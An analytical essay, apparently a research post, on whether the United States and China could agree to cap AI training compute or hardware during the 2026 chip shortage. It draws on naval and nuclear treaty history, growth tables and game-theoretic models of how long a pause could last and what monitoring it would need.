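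*Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (Davidson, 2026) quotes the scenario's growth rates. Total computing power multiplies by about five each year from 2030 to 2033, then by 1.3 to 2 each year until 2040, when it reaches roughly 10,000 times its 2030 level. According to the plan, extra hardware would let developers use larger models whose reasoning is easier to follow, instead of smaller ones built with riskier methods.

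Davidson worries that if the deal broke down, the race that followed would be much faster. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times more computing power would make AI improve itself about five times faster. On that basis, an uncontrolled race would run about 25 times faster if the deal collapsed in 2033 than if there had been no deal, and about 600 times faster if it collapsed in 2040. A commenter objected that some research takes a fixed amount of time no matter how many chips are available, so the higher figure is especially doubtful. Katō Kanji complained in 1921 that a limit on ships left American factories free to outbuild Japan once the limit lapsed. Under Plan A, both sides would build the factories while the treaty was in force.

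To address this problem, the plan would let each side destroy the other's computing power. The United States would put its new data centres in Mongolia, within reach of Chinese forces, and China would put its own in Canada. Davidson doubts that either government would carry out the destruction, because by then most of the economy would depend on the machines. He leans towards the opposite plan, which would ban new data centres and chip factories at first and let software improve slowly.

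*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the two countries would have no procedure to settle disagreements short of destruction. A Plan A author replied that even a loosely structured deal would improve on the present situation, and invited better ideas.

The team that wrote Plan A does not expect governments to adopt it. Rodriguez and Cox report that the team puts the chance of something like the plan happening at 5 to 20 percent. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, gives 3 to 15 percent, and adds that the team sees a 48 percent chance of the agreement collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. The team chose a slowdown over a complete halt partly because it expects any treaty to end eventually.

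### Memory, packaging and electricity

Since 2025 AI companies have wanted more computing power than their suppliers can deliver. Memory is one bottleneck. An AI chip needs stacks of very fast memory beside the processor, and three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all of it. In October 2025 SK Hynix said it had sold everything it would produce in 2026. Micron did not expect the first output from its new Idaho factory until mid-2027.

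Manufacturers must also join the memory and the processor on a shared base, a step called advanced packaging. The Taiwanese company TSMC does most of this work and also makes most of the processors. Finished chips then need sites with enough electricity to run them. In late 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that a shortage of such sites had replaced a shortage of chips as his company's main problem.

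These are all capacity limits, since buyers would pay for more. They resemble the British gun turret shortage of the 1930s, when only one private firm could make the turrets and hulls had to wait for them. Adding processor factories does little good without enough memory, and neither helps much without enough electricity.

But the supply of AI chips kept growing during the shortage. According to outside estimates, the world had roughly 15 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2026, and the total had been growing a little over threefold a year. Suppliers were also spending heavily to expand. In January 2026 TSMC said it would invest $52–56 billion that year, up from about $41 billion in 2025.

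The shortage probably affects the largest training runs less than AI services. A hundred thousand H100s would be less than 1 percent of the world's stock, so a rich company can find enough for one very large run by moving chips away from other work. It then serves fewer customers or runs fewer experiments.

Epoch AI's 2024 analysis *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* considered four possible obstacles to growth, which were electricity, chip manufacturing, a lack of training data, and unavoidable delays as data moves through a computer. It found electricity and chip manufacturing the most restrictive, but concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be feasible by 2030. That is 400 times the Grok 4 estimate, and reaching it by the end of 2030 would require growth of about threefold a year. The analysis predates the memory shortage, so its forecast may be too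 high, but growth could be well below the forecast and still be very fast.

### Export controls

American rules place an additional limit on China by barring its companies from buying Nvidia's best chips, though some have rented these chips in other countries. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, a 2025 proposal, estimates that the United States controls about 75 percent of the world's AI computing power.

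On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department released a rule meant to stop companies from using remote computing to get around existing controls, according to its export control agency, BIS (2026). Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will give a company based in China, or in certain other countries, more than a set amount of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that the rule can also apply to chips already installed abroad if their use changes. The rule adds licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

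The threshold equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which credits the calculation to TechCrunch. Based on the first table, 750 H100s could reach MIRI's proposed cap in about a month but would need 42 years to match the Grok 4 estimate. The United States is therefore trying to keep its rival's rented computing power far below that of leading developers, without a treaty or a limit on itself.

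China has not bought all the chips it is allowed to buy. The best Nvidia chip it can get with a licence is the H200, but the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few of them as they tried to develop their own supply. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* also quotes his view that Chinese chips are "probably many years behind." If he is right about the orders, American controls are only part of the reason for China's shortage. Its government seems willing to accept less computing power now to depend less on the United States later.

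### How soon a cap would bind

A cap of 10²⁴ operations would have an immediate effect. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a forecast from April 2025, counts about 30 publicly available models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, over ten times the cap, and two with more than 10²⁶. The cap is 1/500 of the estimate for Grok 4.

This cap has quickly become more severe. When the 2023 treaty proposed the same figure, it was about a 20-fold cut from GPT-4's training compute. The largest published estimate of training compute then grew 25-fold in a little over two years, or about fourfold a year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* gives a similar rate of four to five times a year over the past decade.

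Developers now publish much less about their training runs, so the size of the largest run is uncertain. If the maximum had kept growing from September 2025 to November 2026, it would have reached about 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations at 2.5-fold yearly growth, 2.5 × 10²⁷ at fourfold growth or 3.3 × 10²⁷ at fivefold growth. A cap of 10²⁴ operations would then be 1,500 to 3,300 times smaller than the largest run. These figures are extrapolations, not estimates of any actual model's training compute.

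Governments might prefer to set the cap above what anyone has yet done. It would begin to bind after this many years:

years = log(cap ÷ largest run today) ÷ log(yearly growth)

| Yearly growth of the largest run | Cap at 2 times today's largest run | Cap at 10 times | Cap at 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 0.4 years | 1.4 years | 2.9 years |
| 4-fold | 0.5 years | 1.7 years | 3.3 years |
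| 2.5-fold | 0.8 years | 2.5 years | 5.0 years |
| 1.43-fold | 1.9 years | 6.5 years | 12.9 years |

The last row shows what would happen if developers stopped increasing their budgets. Alexander says the price of a given amount of computing power falls by about 30 percent a year, so the same money buys 1.43 times as much each year. Even with flat budgets, training runs would reach a cap of ten times today's largest run in six or seven years.

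Part of the slack could disappear before a treaty took effect. New START entered into force ten months after Obama and Medvedev signed it. If the largest training run grew fourfold a year, it would roughly triple in ten months, so a cap set at ten times the largest run at signing would be only about three times the largest run when the treaty entered into force.

Once a compute cap started to bind, the sacrifice it required would also grow much faster than in the invented example of the two fleets, where State B was giving up a third of the ships it wanted by year five. Five years of 2.5-fold annual growth would multiply the size of the largest run by almost 100, so a cap at ten times today's level would make that run about 90 percent smaller than it would otherwise have been. With fourfold annual growth, it would be 99 percent smaller.

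Better algorithms would offset some of the loss, just as putting several warheads on each missile offset the launcher limits in SALT I. If the computation needed to reach a given level of ability fell by two-thirds each year, roughly the recent pace, then in under six years 10²⁴ operations would be enough to train a model that now takes 5 × 10²⁶. Progress might well be slower under a cap, because researchers test many new methods in large experiments. One participant in the discussion of Plan A thought that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on scale. If so, a compute cap would restrict software much more than its text suggests.

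### What the American and Chinese governments have agreed

In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel on AI safety, CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The White House also announced a continuing "Super Intelligence Dialogue," which China called the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI.

Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen on 19 November, in a meeting before Putin joined them for the summit that produced the declaration on nuclear risk. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a person involved. According to a Chinese account relayed in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi called for the two countries to prevent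 security risks and keep AI under human control. Reuters reported that Trump said they had agreed that AI guardrails were good.

Neither government has explained how the military understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it, as Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. It is probably a shallow commitment in Downs and colleagues' sense, because neither country had said it wanted to let AI start a major operation by itself. Neither government reported any agreement from the meeting that would limit training runs or hardware.

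The American government has shown little interest in limiting American developers' computing power. Bessent said the understanding had nothing to do with the competition over AI, and that American companies needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The new export rule took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

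China promised more cooperation on AI in its account of the talks, but its commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures against the rule earlier that week. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* adds that China's suspension of a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire later in November. Chipmakers use all three, so China has some power to worsen the American shortage.

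## Would scarcity make a compute cap cheap to accept?

The chip shortage of 2026 gives governments a chance to cap computing power at roughly the level their companies can reach anyway. Such a cap would restrict companies little for the first year or so. It would then become restrictive much faster than the naval and nuclear caps did, because the supply of chips keeps growing during the shortage. Better software would meanwhile weaken the cap's effect on what AI models can do.

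### The case for signing during a shortage

If the United States and China each agreed to hold no more AI chips than it expected to have a year from now, neither would give up anything in that year. Each would also get the other's promise not to race ahead once supplies recovered, which is what Katō Tomosaburō wanted from the Americans in 1921.

The deal could save both countries a lot of money. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reports that the largest AI companies are planning infrastructure costing tens to hundreds of billions of dollars. While chips are scarce, some of that money probably raises chip prices without adding to the supply. If companies in both countries spent less, the countries could end up in about the same relative position.

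Waiting would make a cap harder to accept, because once the new factories and data centres are running, a government would have to order companies to leave finished equipment idle. The United States did something similar in 1922, when it scrapped battleships that were well along in construction, but few governments have followed its example.

This argument supports only a cap near present levels, not the proposed 10²⁴ operations, which leading developers passed years ago.

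### Money without chips

In 1921 Japan and Britain lacked the money for the ships they had planned, whereas AI companies in 2026 have money but lack chips. Epoch AI, using Anthropic's building plans as a test case, concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth. The closest treaty case is therefore Germany in 1935, which had the money for a larger navy but not the shipyards to build it quickly.

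The Anglo-German agreement was easy to sign, stopped almost no ships from being built, and gave nobody in Germany a financial reason to defend it. When a state is short of money, its finance ministry wants a cap to save money, as Hamaguchi's government did in 1930. A shortage of capacity is different, because companies have already placed orders and their suppliers are building factories to fill them. If a cap outlasted the shortage, some of those factories would not have enough customers, so the companies would probably lobby against it.

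A rival would have some warning before a capacity limit eased, because the largest developers need new data centres and chip factories, which take several years to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* explains that a developer spending less than $30 million on computing power can rent chips with almost no wait.

The companies' budgets could still become the limit. Epoch AI notes that the planned spending is far above the companies' current profits and may exceed what they can raise themselves. If investors lost confidence, the companies might welcome a cap that also restrained their competitors. But confidence can return quickly, and the cap would then start to constrain the companies with little warning.

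### Unequal shortages

American companies are waiting for memory, chip packaging and electricity, while export controls keep China short of the best chips. The United States has about 75 percent of the world's AI computing power and all other countries share the rest, so China must have less than a third as much as the United States.

A freeze at present levels would hold China below 33 percent of the American total, much less than the 60 percent that Japan's admirals resented. An equal cap at the American level would stop American growth immediately but let China more than triple its computing power. An equal cap at China's level would require the United States to shut down more than two-thirds of its computing power.

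Russia had a similar problem in the 1990s, when it wanted START III to lower the warhead cap toward the level of its own shrinking forces. The United States had little reason to hurry, and the two countries never concluded the treaty. China would likewise have reason to want a low common cap on hardware, which the United States would have reason to refuse.

The United States can also restrict China's access to chips without a treaty. A treaty would be worth signing only if it gave the United States something that export controls cannot, such as a limit on the chips China makes for itself. China would be unlikely to accept that limit while the controls remained, because making its own chips is its main way around them.

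Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them, by Boudreaux and colleagues, examines the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put dangerous nuclear activities under an international organisation. Their study concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw it as an attempt to cement American dominance, and that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* likewise casts doubt on whether Beijing would accept limits on its AI development, even though it agreed in 2024 that humans should make any decision to use nuclear weapons.

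A cap on the size of a single training run would be easier to present as fair, because both countries would face the same limit. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites an estimate that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If the gap in training runs is similar, such a cap would begin to restrict China within a year of restricting the United States. That would be a much smaller inequality than a three-to-one ratio in hardware.

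### A short shortage and a long treaty

SALT I ran for five years, and its limit on Soviet missile submarines seems to have started to constrain the Soviet Union at about the time it was due to expire. A compute cap would also need to expire at about the time it started to constrain its parties if it were to stay easy to accept.

The length of the chip shortage is hard to predict, but two to four years seems a reasonable guess because some of the new memory factories will not produce anything before mid-2027. Its length matters less than it appears to, because suppliers are still roughly tripling the world's computing power every year. In the cost formula, K is smaller than D but rising fast.

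The next table shows what this growth would do to a hardware cap set at twice a country's present stock:

| Yearly growth of computing power | Cap begins to bind after | Stock without a cap after 5 years | Stock without a cap after 7 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 1.7 years | 8 times today's | 17 times |
| 2-fold | 1 year | 32 times | 128 times |
| 3-fold | 0.6 years | 243 times | 2,187 times |

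At the recent rate of growth, the cap would start to limit the country in under eight months, probably while the shortage was still going on. Even if growth slowed to 50 percent a year, the country would have only about a quarter of the computing power after five years that it could otherwise have built.

The last two columns use five and seven years because Finke recommends an agreement of five years with a possible extension of two. He bases this partly on a survey of how eight international agreements end. None of them defines what success would look like, so none ends because it has achieved its purpose. Most of the terms he found deal with a state that wants to leave early:

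| Agreement | Duration | Terms for leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | About 14 years, then until someone gives notice | Two years' notice, no reason required |
| START I | 15 years, with a 5-year extension | Six months' notice, citing extraordinary events |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Unlimited | Three months' notice, citing extraordinary events |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | Unlimited | Twelve months' notice, invalid while the state is at war |

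Under Finke's proposal, a new organisation would spend the five years working out when it would be safe to raise the cap. If the parties could not agree on its conditions, they could extend the treaty for two years or let it end. A party could withdraw on four months' notice if extraordinary events required it.

Finke chose a four-month notice period because he worries that a country outside the treaty could obtain enough chips to match the leaders and start building a data centre. The fastest construction of a leading data centre so far took about four months, so a longer notice period might let that country catch up before the members could respond. Among 86 agreements in an earlier study, 28 percent had notice periods of four months or less.

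Finke's four-month notice period would protect a state that withdraws at the expense of the other parties, which would have little time to prepare. If computing power tripled each year, it would grow by 44 percent in those four months. Japan's two years' notice gave the other naval powers time to negotiate a replacement treaty before Japan could legally exceed its limits.

He would omit the withdrawal clause if no outside country could build advanced AI, and cites the relative success of the Washington treaty. But that treaty let any single party end it after the first term, as Japan did. Its record is better evidence for barring withdrawal during a first term than for barring it permanently.

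Under a fixed term, developers who expect the agreement to lapse could also spend its last months preparing to expand, as Finke notes. Britain laid down two battleships on the first day after the naval limits expired, and a company with a finished data centre could start a large training run just as quickly.

### Better algorithms under a fixed cap

The designers of treaty cruisers got only modestly more out of 10,000 tons. Putting several warheads on each missile had a larger effect, and the Soviet Union increased its long-range warheads 2.4-fold in eight years without adding many launchers. If better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result by two-thirds each year, AI developers would make a 2.4-fold gain in about ten months.

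The true rate is uncertain. A 2024 study led by Anson Ho estimated that algorithms had become 22,000 times more efficient over a decade, or about 2.7 times a year. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put the test scores of 179 models on a single scale and found somewhat faster progress than earlier work had. One of their estimates is about tenfold a year, with a range of twofold to 400-fold, but they consider it unreliable.

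*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that the gains depend heavily on scale. For a tiny training run of 10¹⁶ operations, which one H100 could finish in about 20 seconds, it suggests that algorithms may have improved only 20-fold in ten years. Most of the gain at larger scales came from replacing an older type of neural network with the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and from better balancing the size of a model with the amount of text it learns from.

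The table shows how quickly a fixed cap would lose effect at different rates. Its last column compares the proposed cap with the estimate for Grok 4:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Cap is worth this much more after 2 years | After 5 years | Years until 10²⁴ operations do the work of 5 × 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.35-fold (tiny models) | 1.8 times | 4.5 times | 21 |
| 2-fold | 4 times | 32 times | 9 |
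| 3-fold | 9 times | 243 times | 5.7 |
| 10-fold | 100 times | 100,000 times | 2.7 |

The first row is too low for any realistic cap, since 10²⁴ operations is a hundred million times as many as that run used. But it suggests that a strict cap would stay effective longer than a loose one. Progress may also come in jumps, so a cap could work well for years and then lose most of its effect when someone finds a better design.

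Substituting better algorithms for compute would make a cap easier to accept, but it would also make the rival's promise less valuable. Governments that wanted to hold capability steady would have to keep lowering the cap. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a cap of 10²⁶ operations would have to fall to about 4 × 10²³ within five years. The parties would probably argue over each reduction, because they would not know exactly how much the algorithms had improved.

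Developers could also use more computing power outside training. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that letting a finished model compute for longer before it answers can give it new abilities without a new training run. A cap on training would not limit this, just as the Washington treaty did not limit the number of cruisers.

### How long a pause could last

A government that accepts a cap needs time to respond if its rival cheats. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause in AI development between a leading country and a follower six months behind. Both stop making their models more capable, but their stocks of computing power keep growing. A follower that starts cheating later in the pause has more computing power, so it catches up with the paused leader faster. It would need 12 months if it began on the first day, 8.6 months if it began after a year, and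 5.7 months if it began after two.

Gan then works out whether both countries would pay for enough monitoring. In his main example, mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each country, an open race is worth 1.0, and a successful secret advance is worth 3.2. If the rival detects the cheating in time, both countries return to the race. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of timely detection reaches about 32 percent:

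0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 ≈ 2.5

As the catch-up time shrinks, inspectors must find violations faster to keep the chance at 32 percent, and faster detection costs more. Each country gains 1.5 from restraint compared with racing, so it will not spend more than that on monitoring. At the price Gan assumes, 1.5 buys enough monitoring only while the follower needs at least 6.9 months to catch up. The catch-up time falls below 6.9 months after 18.9 months, and both countries would then rather race than pay for monitoring.

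The figure of 18.9 months depends on several assumptions:

- Computing power doubles every six months during the pause, which is due to last 36 months.
- The follower initially owes 81 percent of its progress to ideas that spread from the leader, and this help fades as it catches up.
- If the leader cheats, the follower always has 12 months to respond.
- A country can restart its programme immediately after it detects cheating.
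- Overtaking the frozen leader is enough to win the larger payoff.

The last assumption is doubtful. In Gan's own simulation, a leader that waited out the whole pause while the follower cheated would fall behind but still reach the most advanced level first. He says that the payoffs and monitoring costs are illustrative, so the direction of each effect is more useful than the exact month:

| Change to the main example | Last month in which cooperation is possible |
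|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Computing power doubles every 3 months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every 12 months | about 35 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never possible |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| The countries are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |

The figure for yearly doubling is approximate. It comes from Gan's equations with his other targets unchanged, and it applies only to a pause longer than 36 months. In a 36-month pause, the follower would not have time to catch up before the planned restart if it began cheating after about month 28.

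Slower growth in computing power therefore makes an agreement last longer, which is a better argument for signing during a shortage than how little the parties would give up at first. So far the shortage has not slowed growth very much. Tripling every year means doubling about every seven and a half months, which would extend the agreement in the main example only to about month 23, well short of the five-year pause in Plan A.

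Gan's result also suggests that governments should cap hardware as well as training. If the stock of chips stayed fixed, the follower's catch-up time would not shrink during the pause. But a hardware cap would be more burdensome, since it would also restrict ordinary uses of AI.

### The Washington treaty as a warning

R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China*, an essay from the week before Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, uses the Washington treaty to argue against any binding limit on AI. It says the naval powers spent years designing their fleets around the treaty, and then Japan withdrew in 1934 and began building without restriction. R Street concludes that the treaty favoured the country willing to defect, and recommends talks, crisis channels and voluntary norms instead. The summit produced something close to this. China's foreign ministry confirmed that the two leaders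 had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026).

The essay gets the history of Japan's exit partly wrong. Japan gave notice in 1934 but remained bound by the limits until the end of 1936. The American navy was weak in the early 1930s mainly because Congress had not paid for the ships the treaties allowed. Leaving improved Japan's position for only a few years and exposed it to a building race it could not win.

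R Street's argument is stronger for Britain, where the long gap in battleship orders weakened the arms industry and slowed rearmament. A country that stopped building AI data centres for a decade might lose skilled workers and suppliers in the same way. However, a compute treaty could let governments pay companies to keep spare capacity, as the naval treaties did.

The essay's second example is the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union signed before secretly building one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history. This is a more worrying precedent for AI than the naval treaty, because a secret training run could go undetected until the model was finished. Japan left the naval treaty openly, so better inspection would not have changed much.

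R Street also argues that AI has "no equivalent of naval tonnage," because the number of parameters in a model (the values it learns in training) is a poor guide to its abilities. But governments can count chips. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced ones, so a system to track them would need the cooperation of only a few companies. Tonnage was an imperfect measure too, since Italy understated the weight of its cruisers. The more serious difference is that the AI capability a given amount of compute can produce grows several-fold every year, while the power of a ton of warship did not.

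### What inspectors would learn

Coe and Vaynman's argument that inspection can expose weaknesses applies strongly to AI, because the same chips may serve customers, train new models and analyse intelligence, whereas a missile silo has one purpose. Daley explains that inspectors checking whether a training run stayed under a cap might need to see how many chips a site has, how it connects them and what they are doing. They could also learn from this how quickly the country could mobilise its computing power and where its bottlenecks are.

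This security risk remains during a shortage and may increase. A country short of chips would have to show its rival exactly what it lacks. If Chinese data centres depended on one kind of imported memory, for example, American officials could use an inspection report to decide which exports to block next. American companies would have similar worries about gallium and germanium, whose export China has already restricted once.

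Better technology may not solve the problem, because the software that finds hidden training runs can also extract secrets from the same data. Daley describes a cycle in which a country shares less because it fears spying, its rival becomes less certain that the country is complying, and politicians then demand more access. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. They could not settle this or several other disputes, and the treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, which most needed inspectors.

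He suggests designing monitoring systems that reveal only whether a country has complied, and letting the inspected country check what the systems record. Nobody has yet shown that this would work against a determined government.

Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses, so his calculation leaves out this loss of security. In his main example, a rise of about 75 percent in the cost of monitoring would make cooperation impossible from the first day. If governments valued their secrets that highly, they would refuse inspection even if the cap itself required them to give up nothing.
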